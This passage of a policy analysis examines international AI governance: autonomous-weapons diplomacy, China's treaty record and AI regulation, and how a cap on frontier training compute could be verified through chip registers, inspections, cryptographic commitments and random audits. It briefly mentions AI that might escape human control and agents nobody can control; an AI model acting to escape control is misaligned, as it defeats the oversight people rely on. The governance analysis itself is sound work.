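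The Council of Europe's convention is legally binding but covers less of the problem. Its parties must address risks from private companies and make sure that AI systems used by public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They report on what they have done to a conference of the parties. But the convention excludes national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, so the military and intelligence uses that most worry rival governments are mostly exempt. The United States signed in September 2024 under Biden. Russia lost its seat in the Council of Europe in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and China took no part in the negotiations. Once the convention is in force, the parties could invite China to join, but only if they all agreed.

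### Votes on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, far longer than they have discussed frontier models. China says it supports a ban, but on terms that would forbid very little. In a 2022 paper, Chinese diplomats described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, has no human control at any stage, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and learns beyond what its makers expected. A weapon that lacked any one of these traits would be legal, so an army could keep a drone that hunts people on its own by fitting it with an off switch.

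Votes in the UN General Assembly show more clearly where the three powers stand. In 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons and requested a report on the problem. The United States voted in favour, China abstained and Russia voted against. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 to call for work towards a legal instrument. This time the United States, after a change of president, joined Russia in opposing the measure, and China abstained again.

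Voluntary promises on military AI followed a similar course. China and the United States both endorsed a call for responsible use at a summit in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, the United States endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and China and the United States were not among them.

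The United States opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty at the Geneva talks of November 2026, which ended without a commitment to binding rules. That same month, Bessent praised Trump and Xi for agreeing that humans must be involved in major military action. An American official could defend both positions, because a promise between two leaders leaves each army to decide what "involved" means, without the challenges from other governments that a treaty would allow.

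## Does China want binding limits on AI, and could it carry them out?

Chinese leaders have called for international rules on AI since 2023, but they have never publicly offered to cap their own companies' training runs or let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre. Nobody has tested whether they would. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). While the United States opposes such rules, China can call for them with little risk of having to follow them.

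### What China asks for and what it offers

In October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's position in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Much of it is about what other countries should stop doing. China opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which in practice means American chip controls. It wants developers to share AI on open-source terms, and says every country has an equal right to develop the technology, whatever its social system.

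The passages on safety are softer. China supports testing AI systems according to their risk, and wants developers to keep AI under human control. It asks all countries, "especially major countries", which includes China, to be prudent about military AI. But it proposes to move gradually and decide by consensus, so any government could block a rule it disliked. It also supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

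Premier Li Qiang presented a longer action plan in Shanghai in July 2025. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) describes AI as "an international public good". It focuses more on computing infrastructure, data and technical standards than on restraint, although it calls for governments to share information about threats.

Li also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed two weeks later (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). The ministry says the organisation's purpose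 is to promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds wider access to AI technology and the promotion of safe, ethical systems, but neither account mentions limits on AI models.

WAICO fits awkwardly with China's preference for the UN. In September 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, Anadolu Agency reported. But WAICO is independent of the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). António Guterres attended the signing, which helps China to present the two as compatible. China will probably have far more influence over WAICO, which it founded and hosts, than over the General Assembly, where it has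 one vote among 193.

The day after the signing, Xi Jinping gave the most senior statement of the Chinese position. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", measures to "forestall loss of control", and a global framework "at an early date". His firm promises were of aid to other countries. China would give developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, set up cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union, and share an AI weather-warning system with 30 countries. The speech does not show whether China intends to accept any limits on AI.

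Granting China's requests would reduce the United States' lead, while China gives up little by providing the aid. Xi told the same audience that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and in November, just after Washington had tightened its chip controls, he spoke in Shenzhen against protectionism (AsiaOne's *China's Xi calls for free and open trade at APEC summit* (2026)). China would therefore probably want better access to chips in return for any limit on training. The American government would find that hard to accept, since more chips would make it easier for China to exceed the limit.

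### Treaties kept, broken and avoided

China's record contains evidence for almost any view of its intentions.

| Commitment | China's legal position | What China has done |
|---|---|---|
| BWC | Joined in 1984 | Filed yearly reports since 1989, but the United States alleges an undeclared past programme |
| NPT | Joined in 1992 as a recognised nuclear power | A state company sold parts to Pakistan's enrichment programme in the mid-1990s |
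| CWC | Ratified in 1997 | Declared former production plants and hosted hundreds of inspections |
| Nuclear test ban | Signed in 1996, never ratified | No announced test since July 1996, but the United States alleges a secret one in 2020 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Joined in 1991 | Factories broke the ban on one chemical, and the government later stopped most of it |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Ratified in 1996 | Rejected a binding ruling on the South China Sea in 2016 |
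| Limits on nuclear arsenals | None | Refused three-way talks on limits, but agreed in November 2026 to discuss nuclear risks |

The CWC is the most intrusive arms-control treaty China has accepted. OPCW inspectors regularly visit Chinese chemical plants, and verified the closure of the old weapons plants that China had declared. Joining also brought China an unusual benefit, because the treaty obliges Japan to destroy the hundreds of thousands of chemical shells its troops left in China in 1945. The United States says it can't certify that China fully complies, because of Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. It has not accused China of keeping a stockpile.

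The nuclear sale to Pakistan is harder to defend. The state company supplied about 5,000 ring magnets, a part for centrifuges, to a laboratory that was enriching uranium without international safeguards. China told the United States that its leaders had not known of the sale. Washington decided against sanctions, and in 1996 China promised not to help unsafeguarded nuclear sites. Outsiders could not tell whether the government had failed to police the company or had known of the sale and denied it. They might face the same problem with a forbidden training run.

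China and the United States have both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but neither has ratified it. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The treaty organisation's sensors had not identified a nuclear explosion, though they could miss a very small one.

China has kept out of limits on the size of nuclear arsenals. It has long argued that its own is far smaller than the American and Russian ones, Reuters noted in November 2026. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the other two at more than 5,000 each. In Shenzhen the three governments promised to discuss nuclear risks, though China suspended arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 in protest at arms sales to Taiwan. Its argument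 about arsenals would also apply to any AI agreement that fixed each country's total computing power near present levels. A cap on the largest single training run would be easier for China to accept, because the limit would be the same for every country.

Neither China nor the United States is likely to let foreign judges settle whether it has broken an AI agreement. In July 2016, in a case the Philippines brought under the law of the sea convention, a tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea. Such rulings are binding under the convention, but China, which had refused to take part, called this one null and void and carried on as before. The United States has never joined the convention, and it ignored a 1986 judgment by the International Court of Justice over its support for rebels in Nicaragua.

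The Montreal Protocol may be a better guide to AI than nuclear arms treaties are, because it regulates products that private companies make. By 2010 it had banned production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. In 2018 scientists reported that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected, and measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. An environmental group found foam makers there who used the gas openly because it was cheap. Chinese officials at first doubted the scale of the problem, then raided factories, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to about their earlier level. China had failed to enforce a treaty it had joined, and it corrected the failure after foreigners produced evidence that it couldn't easily dispute. But China might have a strategic reason to protect an AI company, which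 it didn't have for the foam makers.

A promise about hacking had a worse outcome. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks to help its own companies. Security firms saw such attacks from China decline for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The agreement was only a political commitment, and nobody was assigned to check compliance.

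### The Tianjin guidelines

China has also promoted rules of its own. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are ten voluntary principles for scientists on matters such as training, managing risky research and taking care in publishing results. Tianjin University drew them up with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an international network of science academies, which endorsed them in 2021. China has tried for years to get BWC members to recognise them.

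In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence about the guidelines from the BWC working group's draft report. According to CBW Events, Iran suggested that the group only "take note" of them. China replied that an earlier draft had said "endorse", and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

The guidelines would not have restrained a weapons programme, so China gave up little by supporting them. The American objection is harder to explain by what the guidelines say, since an American university helped to write them. Washington may have wanted to deny China a diplomatic success. If so, American officials made it easier for China to argue that the United States rejects rules because of who proposes them.

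### The case against trusting China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that no AI treaty would restrain China. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They believe China wants arms control for two reasons. It is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. In their view, it also intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will make American companies obey while the Communist Party makes sure Chinese companies do not have to.

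They expect inspections to fail because the same model can draft a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help design a protein, and inspectors would have nothing to count. They also see WAICO as an attempt to build a rival institution in which China sets the rules. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people instead of negotiating.

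The best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence estimates reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper, but the estimate comes from an American firm. The figures probably understate the gap, since scores bunch together as tests become too easy, and American companies still have far more advanced chips. The evidence supports Dodge and Hochberg more strongly on hardware than on models.

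China has not behaved as if it wants limits on AI in order to hold back its rivals. A country that is behind does gain from a cap, because it can catch up to the limit while the leader waits, but a government with that plan would propose a ceiling on training. China has mostly asked for chips, open models and a share in writing the rules. Meeting those requests could still damage the American lead, as Dodge and Hochberg argue when they compare it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread nuclear skills, some of which ended up in weapons programmes.

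Their evidence that China intends to cheat is thin, and they cite no Chinese document or order. They say that China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, then turn to Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. The trade record gives them some support. Under a 2020 deal with the United States, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, and by the economist Chad Bown's count it bought none of the extra. The pandemic explains only part of that shortfall. But China has often changed its rules after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, as in 2015, when it dropped its export quotas on rare earths.

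Germany and the Soviet Union show that a determined dictatorship can cheat, but they reveal little about what China would do. Soviet behaviour itself varied, from running illegal germ factories to destroying missiles in front of American inspectors. China's own lapses are more relevant. In most of them, it openly stayed out of a treaty or defied a ruling. The ring magnet sales and the hacking were secret, and there may have been other secret lapses that nobody has discovered.

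Dodge and Hochberg are more convincing about the difference in legal systems. An American company that broke a treaty-based law could face prosecutors, shareholders and its own staff in open court, whereas in China the party can quietly tell a regulator not to enforce the law. They go too far in claiming that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating", because the CIA's copy of a Soviet germ bomb was at best of doubtful legality under the biological weapons ban. But they are right that an agreement relying on each country's courts would bind the United States more tightly than China.

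Their alternative, denial, is also hard to enforce. They report that Singapore charged three men over servers with restricted chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organizations sought such chips through cloud services. They cite independent estimates that the West's control over key supplies will lose half its force in five to ten years, and they think the decline could take ten years only if the controls are properly enforced. Even if they are right that denial works better than a treaty today, the United States may have less to offer China in a later negotiation.

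Some people who favour talks doubt that arms control is the right approach. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China for the American government, told an audience in Washington in October that arms control was not a suitable framework yet, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data they would need to negotiate. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanging methods for testing whether a model might escape control, which would not require restraint from either side (China Daily).

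### Whose control?

The strongest reason to think China might want a limit for its own sake is the party's fear of losing control of anything important. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says Xi's July speech was his first known reference to the danger of losing control of AI in particular. In January he had used the phrase about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group notes that he also gave unusual prominence to risks "inherent" in the technology. She suggests that Chinese leaders treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are near the frontier.

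Arcesati notes, however, that Chinese officials use "controllable" to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for Chinese technology. A chatbot that discusses the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square is out of control in the political sense, though it endangers nobody. She sees no clear sign that Chinese leaders share many AI researchers' worry that a very capable system might pursue aims its makers did not intend.

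The different meanings matter less if they lead to the same rule. The Chinese Communist Party has allowed no rival centre of power since 1949, so it has good reason to dislike AI that ignores instructions, whatever it thinks of the research on the subject. Scott Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and AI that helps terrorists to obtain biological weapons (Anadolu Agency). China has much the same interest as the United States in preventing both. But the party's concern for control also makes it wary of foreign inspectors, who would learn what Chinese companies and security services do with AI, so it may be willing to limit a model but refuse to prove that it has done so.

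Open-weight models will be an early test of how seriously China takes the danger. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, takes Xi's speech to mean that China isn't ready to stop releasing them, because they spread Chinese technology around the world. She also expects stricter testing before release. Arcesati mentions reports that China may restrict foreign access to some models, but the motive could be to protect valuable technology as much as to prevent harm.

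### Rules that start at the launch

China already regulates AI services more closely than the United States does. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Legally this is a filing, but in practice it works like a licence, because officials test the model and can delay its launch. Hundreds of services have registered. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, companies should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about politics, and at least 90 per cent of sampled answers should pass.

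This gives the state a list of companies, contacts within them, and officials who know how to test a model. But the rules apply when a company offers a service to the public in China, and they exempt models that a laboratory develops and keeps to itself. A limit on training would have to apply months earlier, before there was any product to test, and the CAC would need to know how many chips a company was using and for what. Lu says China's demands on the underlying models are still modest.

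The party has other ways to make companies obey. It has committees inside most large firms, and state funds hold small stakes with special rights in some internet companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history at the time, and Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators in public. Xi could probably have a Chinese laboratory's training run stopped within a day.

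Routine enforcement is weaker. Chinese regulators often work in campaigns, with a burst of inspections and fines followed by a long quiet period. They also answer to the party. The CAC is both a government agency and the office of a party commission that Xi chairs, and no Chinese court would overrule that commission. Such a regulator can punish a company that defies the leadership but can't refuse the leadership an exception. Some treaty proposals assume that every member will set up an independent AI regulator, which China will not do. American regulators have also become less independent. In 2025, for example, Donald Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

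Exceptions are most likely for the armed forces. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China encourages companies and universities to share technology with the military, which answers to its own party commission and is outside the CAC's authority. A data centre could train a commercial model one month and a military one the next. The same difficulty arises in the United States, where leading AI companies also work for the Pentagon. But their contracts are easier to find out about, and one of them has fought in court over how the Pentagon may use its technology, which no Chinese company could do with China's military.

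### Local officials and hidden machines

Local governments would do much of the daily enforcement, but they want growth and like hosting famous AI companies. They could undermine the limits, as some local officials did with air pollution controls. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air monitors to lower the readings, and a court convicted several of them in 2017. Compliance improved after Beijing sent out inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities.

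The closest Chinese precedent for a limit on computing is the campaign against bitcoin mining, which, like AI, uses warehouses of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The government ordered miners to shut down in 2021 and quickly closed the big sites, but it could not get rid of the small ones. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from nearly half in April to almost nothing in July, then recovered to about a fifth by September. Some miners had probably never stopped and had only hidden their location.

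That result is moderately encouraging for AI. Training a frontier model needs thousands of chips working closely together, so it resembles the large mining sites more than the machines in people's basements. But a company could divide its work into several runs, each below the legal threshold, and combine the results. American export controls have also led to chip smuggling, and the owners of smuggled chips already have a reason to hide them from foreigners. An agreement that required China to declare all its advanced chips might need an amnesty for the smuggled ones, which would annoy the American officials who have spent years trying to keep such chips out of China.

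### Nuclear power as a model

China's nuclear power industry shows that the state can regulate a dangerous technology competently without an independent regulator. The National Nuclear Safety Administration is part of the environment ministry and under party leadership, yet China has built nearly 60 reactors without a serious accident. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, the government stopped approving new reactors, inspected the existing ones and resumed approvals only in late 2012. It was willing to delay an industry it considered strategic because an accident would have been so damaging.

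IAEA inspectors work in China, although as a recognised nuclear power it is not obliged to admit them. China offers the agency a list of civilian sites, and the agency chooses which to visit. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement, with foreign technicians checking a list of civilian data centres while Chinese officials did most of the supervision. The visits would give both sides practice, but inspectors would learn nothing about any data centre that China had left off the list.

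The comparison has limits. A few state-owned companies run all of China's reactors and gain no military advantage by ignoring safety rules, whereas AI companies are numerous and mostly private, and the government wants them to catch up with the United States. The post-Fukushima pause also did little to weaken China's position abroad, because no rival was going to overtake it in those 19 months. A pause in AI would set China back in its competition with the United States unless the United States paused as well.

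### Russia and the Gulf states

A cap on the largest training runs would hardly affect Russia, which has few advanced chips and no company close to the frontier. Russia cares more about military AI, which it uses in Ukraine, and it has resisted rules on autonomous weapons. It can mainly block agreements, through its Security Council veto and in any forum that works by consensus. It is also a founding member of WAICO, which gives it a voice in Chinese-led diplomacy and perhaps better access to Chinese models. An agreement on training could work without Russia for some time, but an agreement on military use would have to include it, because the armies of Europe and the United States would want to know what they might face.

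Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have no veto, but they can supply cheap energy, money and land. In May 2025 American and Emirati companies announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, which would make it one of the largest in the world. If a cap left out the Gulf, a developer that faced a limit at home could try to train its model there instead.

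The Gulf states depend on American chips, so Washington could make reporting and inspections a condition of each sale. But it also has other reasons to sell. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) appeared beside a headline about looser chip curbs for the Emirates after their support in the conflict with Iran. China is also courting the region, and one of the cooperation centres Xi promised is for the Arab League. If Chinese chips become good enough to replace American ones, the Gulf monarchies will be able to choose the supplier that sets fewer conditions.

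## How could a limit on AI training be checked in a rival state?

Developers need chips, data and algorithms to train an AI model, and only the chips are hard to copy. A company can send a dataset abroad in hours, and a researcher who moves abroad can take a better training method with her. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run needs thousands of them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that this makes controls on computing hardware easier to verify than controls on data or algorithms.

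A few companies also dominate the supply chain for AI chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. The sales records of a few firms therefore cover most of the world's AI chips, though they will cover fewer of China's as its own industry grows. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting computing power instead.

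Inspectors can count chips, and a chip can do only so many operations in an hour. Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors would have nothing to count, in a part of their paper that they say an AI model largely wrote. They are right about trained models, which are files, but not about chips. Their own policy of denying China chips also depends on knowing where chips go. Checking a treaty is harder than enforcing export controls in one respect, because export officials mostly work in friendly countries, while treaty inspectors would need access to data centres in China.

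### How large is a forbidden run?

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an older chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit, can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at most. A real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

Each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so the site draws about 40 megawatts. By the same calculation, smaller training runs would need very different buildings.

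| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Could foreign intelligence find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | Probably |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Unclear |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | Doubtful |
| 10^23 | 29 | 0.04 megawatts | Very unlikely |

The last column is based on rough estimates by Scher and colleagues. They think data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A site that draws 0.4 megawatts uses about as much electricity as a few hundred American homes, so it would be unlikely to stand out in satellite images or to a power company.

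Finding a large data centre also doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The 29,000 chips that need 100 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP could finish a run of 10^24 in one day. Inspectors enforcing the higher limit mainly have to find the large sites and make sure that none spends months on a single run. For the lower limit, they also have to search for small sites and keep a nearly complete account of what every large site does each day.

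### From the chip register to the inspection

Checking a declared data centre in China with 30,000 chips would begin with an inventory. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, each government has 120 days to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, giving the location, type and number of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. It updates the list every 90 days and gives two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the list until inspectors certify their destruction, because a government could otherwise report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere. Other governments can compare the list with manufacturers' sales records. For Chinese-made chips, they would need monitors at the factories, which the draft also provides for.

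The government then keeps all these chips at declared sites, which inspectors should be able to reach from an international airport within 12 hours. Inspectors count the chips, examine the cables between them, and install cameras and seals, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Foreign intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites. Harack and colleagues limit them to this role because spying can reveal a building or a large power line, but can't provide a reliable daily record of what a rival's computers do.

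Inspectors next check the records of use. The operator has to account for all 720,000 chip-hours that the 30,000 chips provide each day, including idle hours. If 20,000 chip-hours went missing each day, the gap would be less than 3 per cent, but in five weeks it would be enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. UN inspectors used the same kind of accounting on Iraq's growth medium.

Equipment at the site would produce a cryptographic commitment for each piece of work, so the operator would not have to hand over its code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. A commitment is a short string of characters that doesn't reveal the data but lets anyone who is later shown the data confirm that it is the same. If the operator altered a line of code afterwards, the new version would not match the string.

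Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce these strings. The first uses the "confidential computing" features already built into some leading AI chips, so it could spread quickly. But a Chinese official would have to trust a chip designed by an American company, and nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The second puts simpler devices in the network equipment around the chips. An older type of factory could make these devices, perhaps while both governments watched. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install them within months of concentrated effort, but say the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale are unknown. Using both methods would make cheating harder, because a flaw in one would not necessarily affect the other.

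The confidential check takes place in a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard, though neither can read its contents. Inspectors choose some of the records at random, and the operator sends the original code and data in encrypted form. Software that both sides have reviewed checks that the data match the earlier strings, reruns part of the work, and tests whether that work was what the operator had declared, and each government learns only the result.

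Random sampling can work well even if inspectors check only a small share of the records. Suppose the operator hid a run of 10^24 FLOP, about 1 per cent of the site's work over 100 days, and falsified its records. If inspectors checked 300 equal pieces of work at random, they would have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, chance of catching at least one false record. This assumes that the software detects every false record it examines, which nobody has shown it can do when a state is trying hard to disguise them. The check might also come too late, since the run could have finished in a day.

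A discrepancy may come from a faulty sensor, so inspectors would start by asking questions. If the answers didn't settle the matter, they would visit the site to recount the chips, trace the cables and interview technicians. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach, so that they don't argue about the definition during a crisis.

### What Oxford thinks governments could check

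Harack and colleagues based their judgments on four pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to train one large model across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors have to cover small sites too. They assume that better algorithms may quickly let developers do far more with the same chips. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty might have to regulate even that work in detail. A system that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

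Possible agreements were sorted into five groups. The table lists data-centre regulation and weapons regulation in separate rows because their results differ so much.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
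| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Rules for training and running models | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" arise because a state that gives away chips or knowledge can't be sure what the recipient will do with them. Better monitoring would help only a little, so that state has to accept some risk of misuse. Pooling resources is easier, because members of a joint institution can see how it uses their contributions. Harack and colleagues cite the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France and West Germany put the industries their arms production depended on under shared control a few years after the Second World War.

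Unlike a limit on training, which would require governments to give something up, the agreements they could check today mostly involve sharing something. The conclusion that data centres could be checked also depends heavily on the five years of effort. Harack and colleagues say that AI computing will stay largely unverifiable unless governments decide to build the system, and that basic problems still need research, including how to inspect the hardware in a data centre and how to secure the neutral data centre against the best hackers in the world.

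AI-enabled weapons remain the hard case because almost nothing in this system applies to them. A drone carries its own small computer and may operate where no inspector can follow. Its owner could replace the software after an inspection. An army would also be reluctant to show how its drones choose targets, since an enemy could use the information to fool them. The promise that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, to keep humans involved in major military action, would be hard to check for the same reasons. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about military data centres. They suggest research on data centres in shipping containers, which foreign inspectors could check and seal before the army moved them to a secret place.

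### Sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, whose leaders published a book in 2025 arguing that AI smarter than people would cause human extinction if anyone built it using anything like present methods. Their November 2025 draft treaty would stop progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it through a council in which each has a veto.

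The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

These limits are very low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the maximum to train V3, released in December 2024. An American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature to train a model much weaker than those it already sells. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low to leave a margin for better algorithms. They accept that no government is ready to agree to such limits, so they propose building up to them in stages, starting with confidence-building and openness.

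Scher and colleagues propose that any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored site. They calculate that 16 chips running at an optimistic speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a small cluster could hardly train a banned model from scratch. But the same chips would reach the 10^23 limit on further training in about ten weeks, so someone could download an open-weight model and train it past that limit on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues say the threshold might have to fall to eight chips, but that would only double the time needed.

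Inspectors would stay at the monitored sites full-time at first. They would measure power, heat and network traffic and have some of the work rerun. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Slower cables between chips might make monitoring easier. With the methods of 2025, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run a finished one, so a site with slow cables could serve customers but could not easily train anything large. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes, blurs this distinction because much of the work is running the model.

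The draft also restricts research, since a limit on computing power would soon fail if scientists kept finding ways to build equally capable AI with less of it. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread across unmonitored sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and believe that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work.

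This part would be hardest to verify in an authoritarian state. The draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee the interviews, and few Chinese scientists would report a secret project with a Chinese official in the room. In the United States, researchers could object that the ban violates free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the question. Tracking people will also achieve less as AI does more of the research. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can do much of the work of AI development, a treaty will also have to control what people do with existing models, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

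Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University would rely less on inspectors who live at the site. They propose a new organisation that would work with industry, as the OPCW does, and monitor remotely, as the nuclear test-ban organisation does with its network of 337 facilities. It would start with data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, plus whatever companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when a member asked or when unusual data automatically triggered a visit. The treaty would also protect each state's right to monitor with its own satellites. In the Uppsala data, all ten clauses protecting that right are in treaties between two states, so including one in a treaty with many members would be new.

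This design suits a high limit, because a new load of 40 megawatts should show up in grid data, while a load of 0.4 megawatts would look like ordinary use by shops and offices. The Uppsala team leaves open how sensitive the automatic triggers should be. If the triggers are too sensitive, inspectors will spend most of their time on false alarms, but less sensitive triggers could miss all but the largest runs.

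### A limit that weakens every year

Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in five years, the time Harack and colleagues allow for building a verification system. Training it would then require 120 chips for 100 days instead of 29,000. A treaty that still set its limit at 10^26 FLOP by then would allow models that would take 243 times that much computing power to train today.

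New data from OpenAI, published in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), suggest that the rate of improvement can change quickly. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, looked at 13 OpenAI models and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

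This does not mean that training has become seven times more efficient, because OpenAI may have used more chips, better methods or both. A limit on computing power would catch only the extra chips. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research all at once. If so, part of the drop was a one-time catch-up. The test data were also limited and came from OpenAI's own code. Even so, a treaty that revised its limit every five years could fall badly behind. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body change the limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States or China can veto the change.

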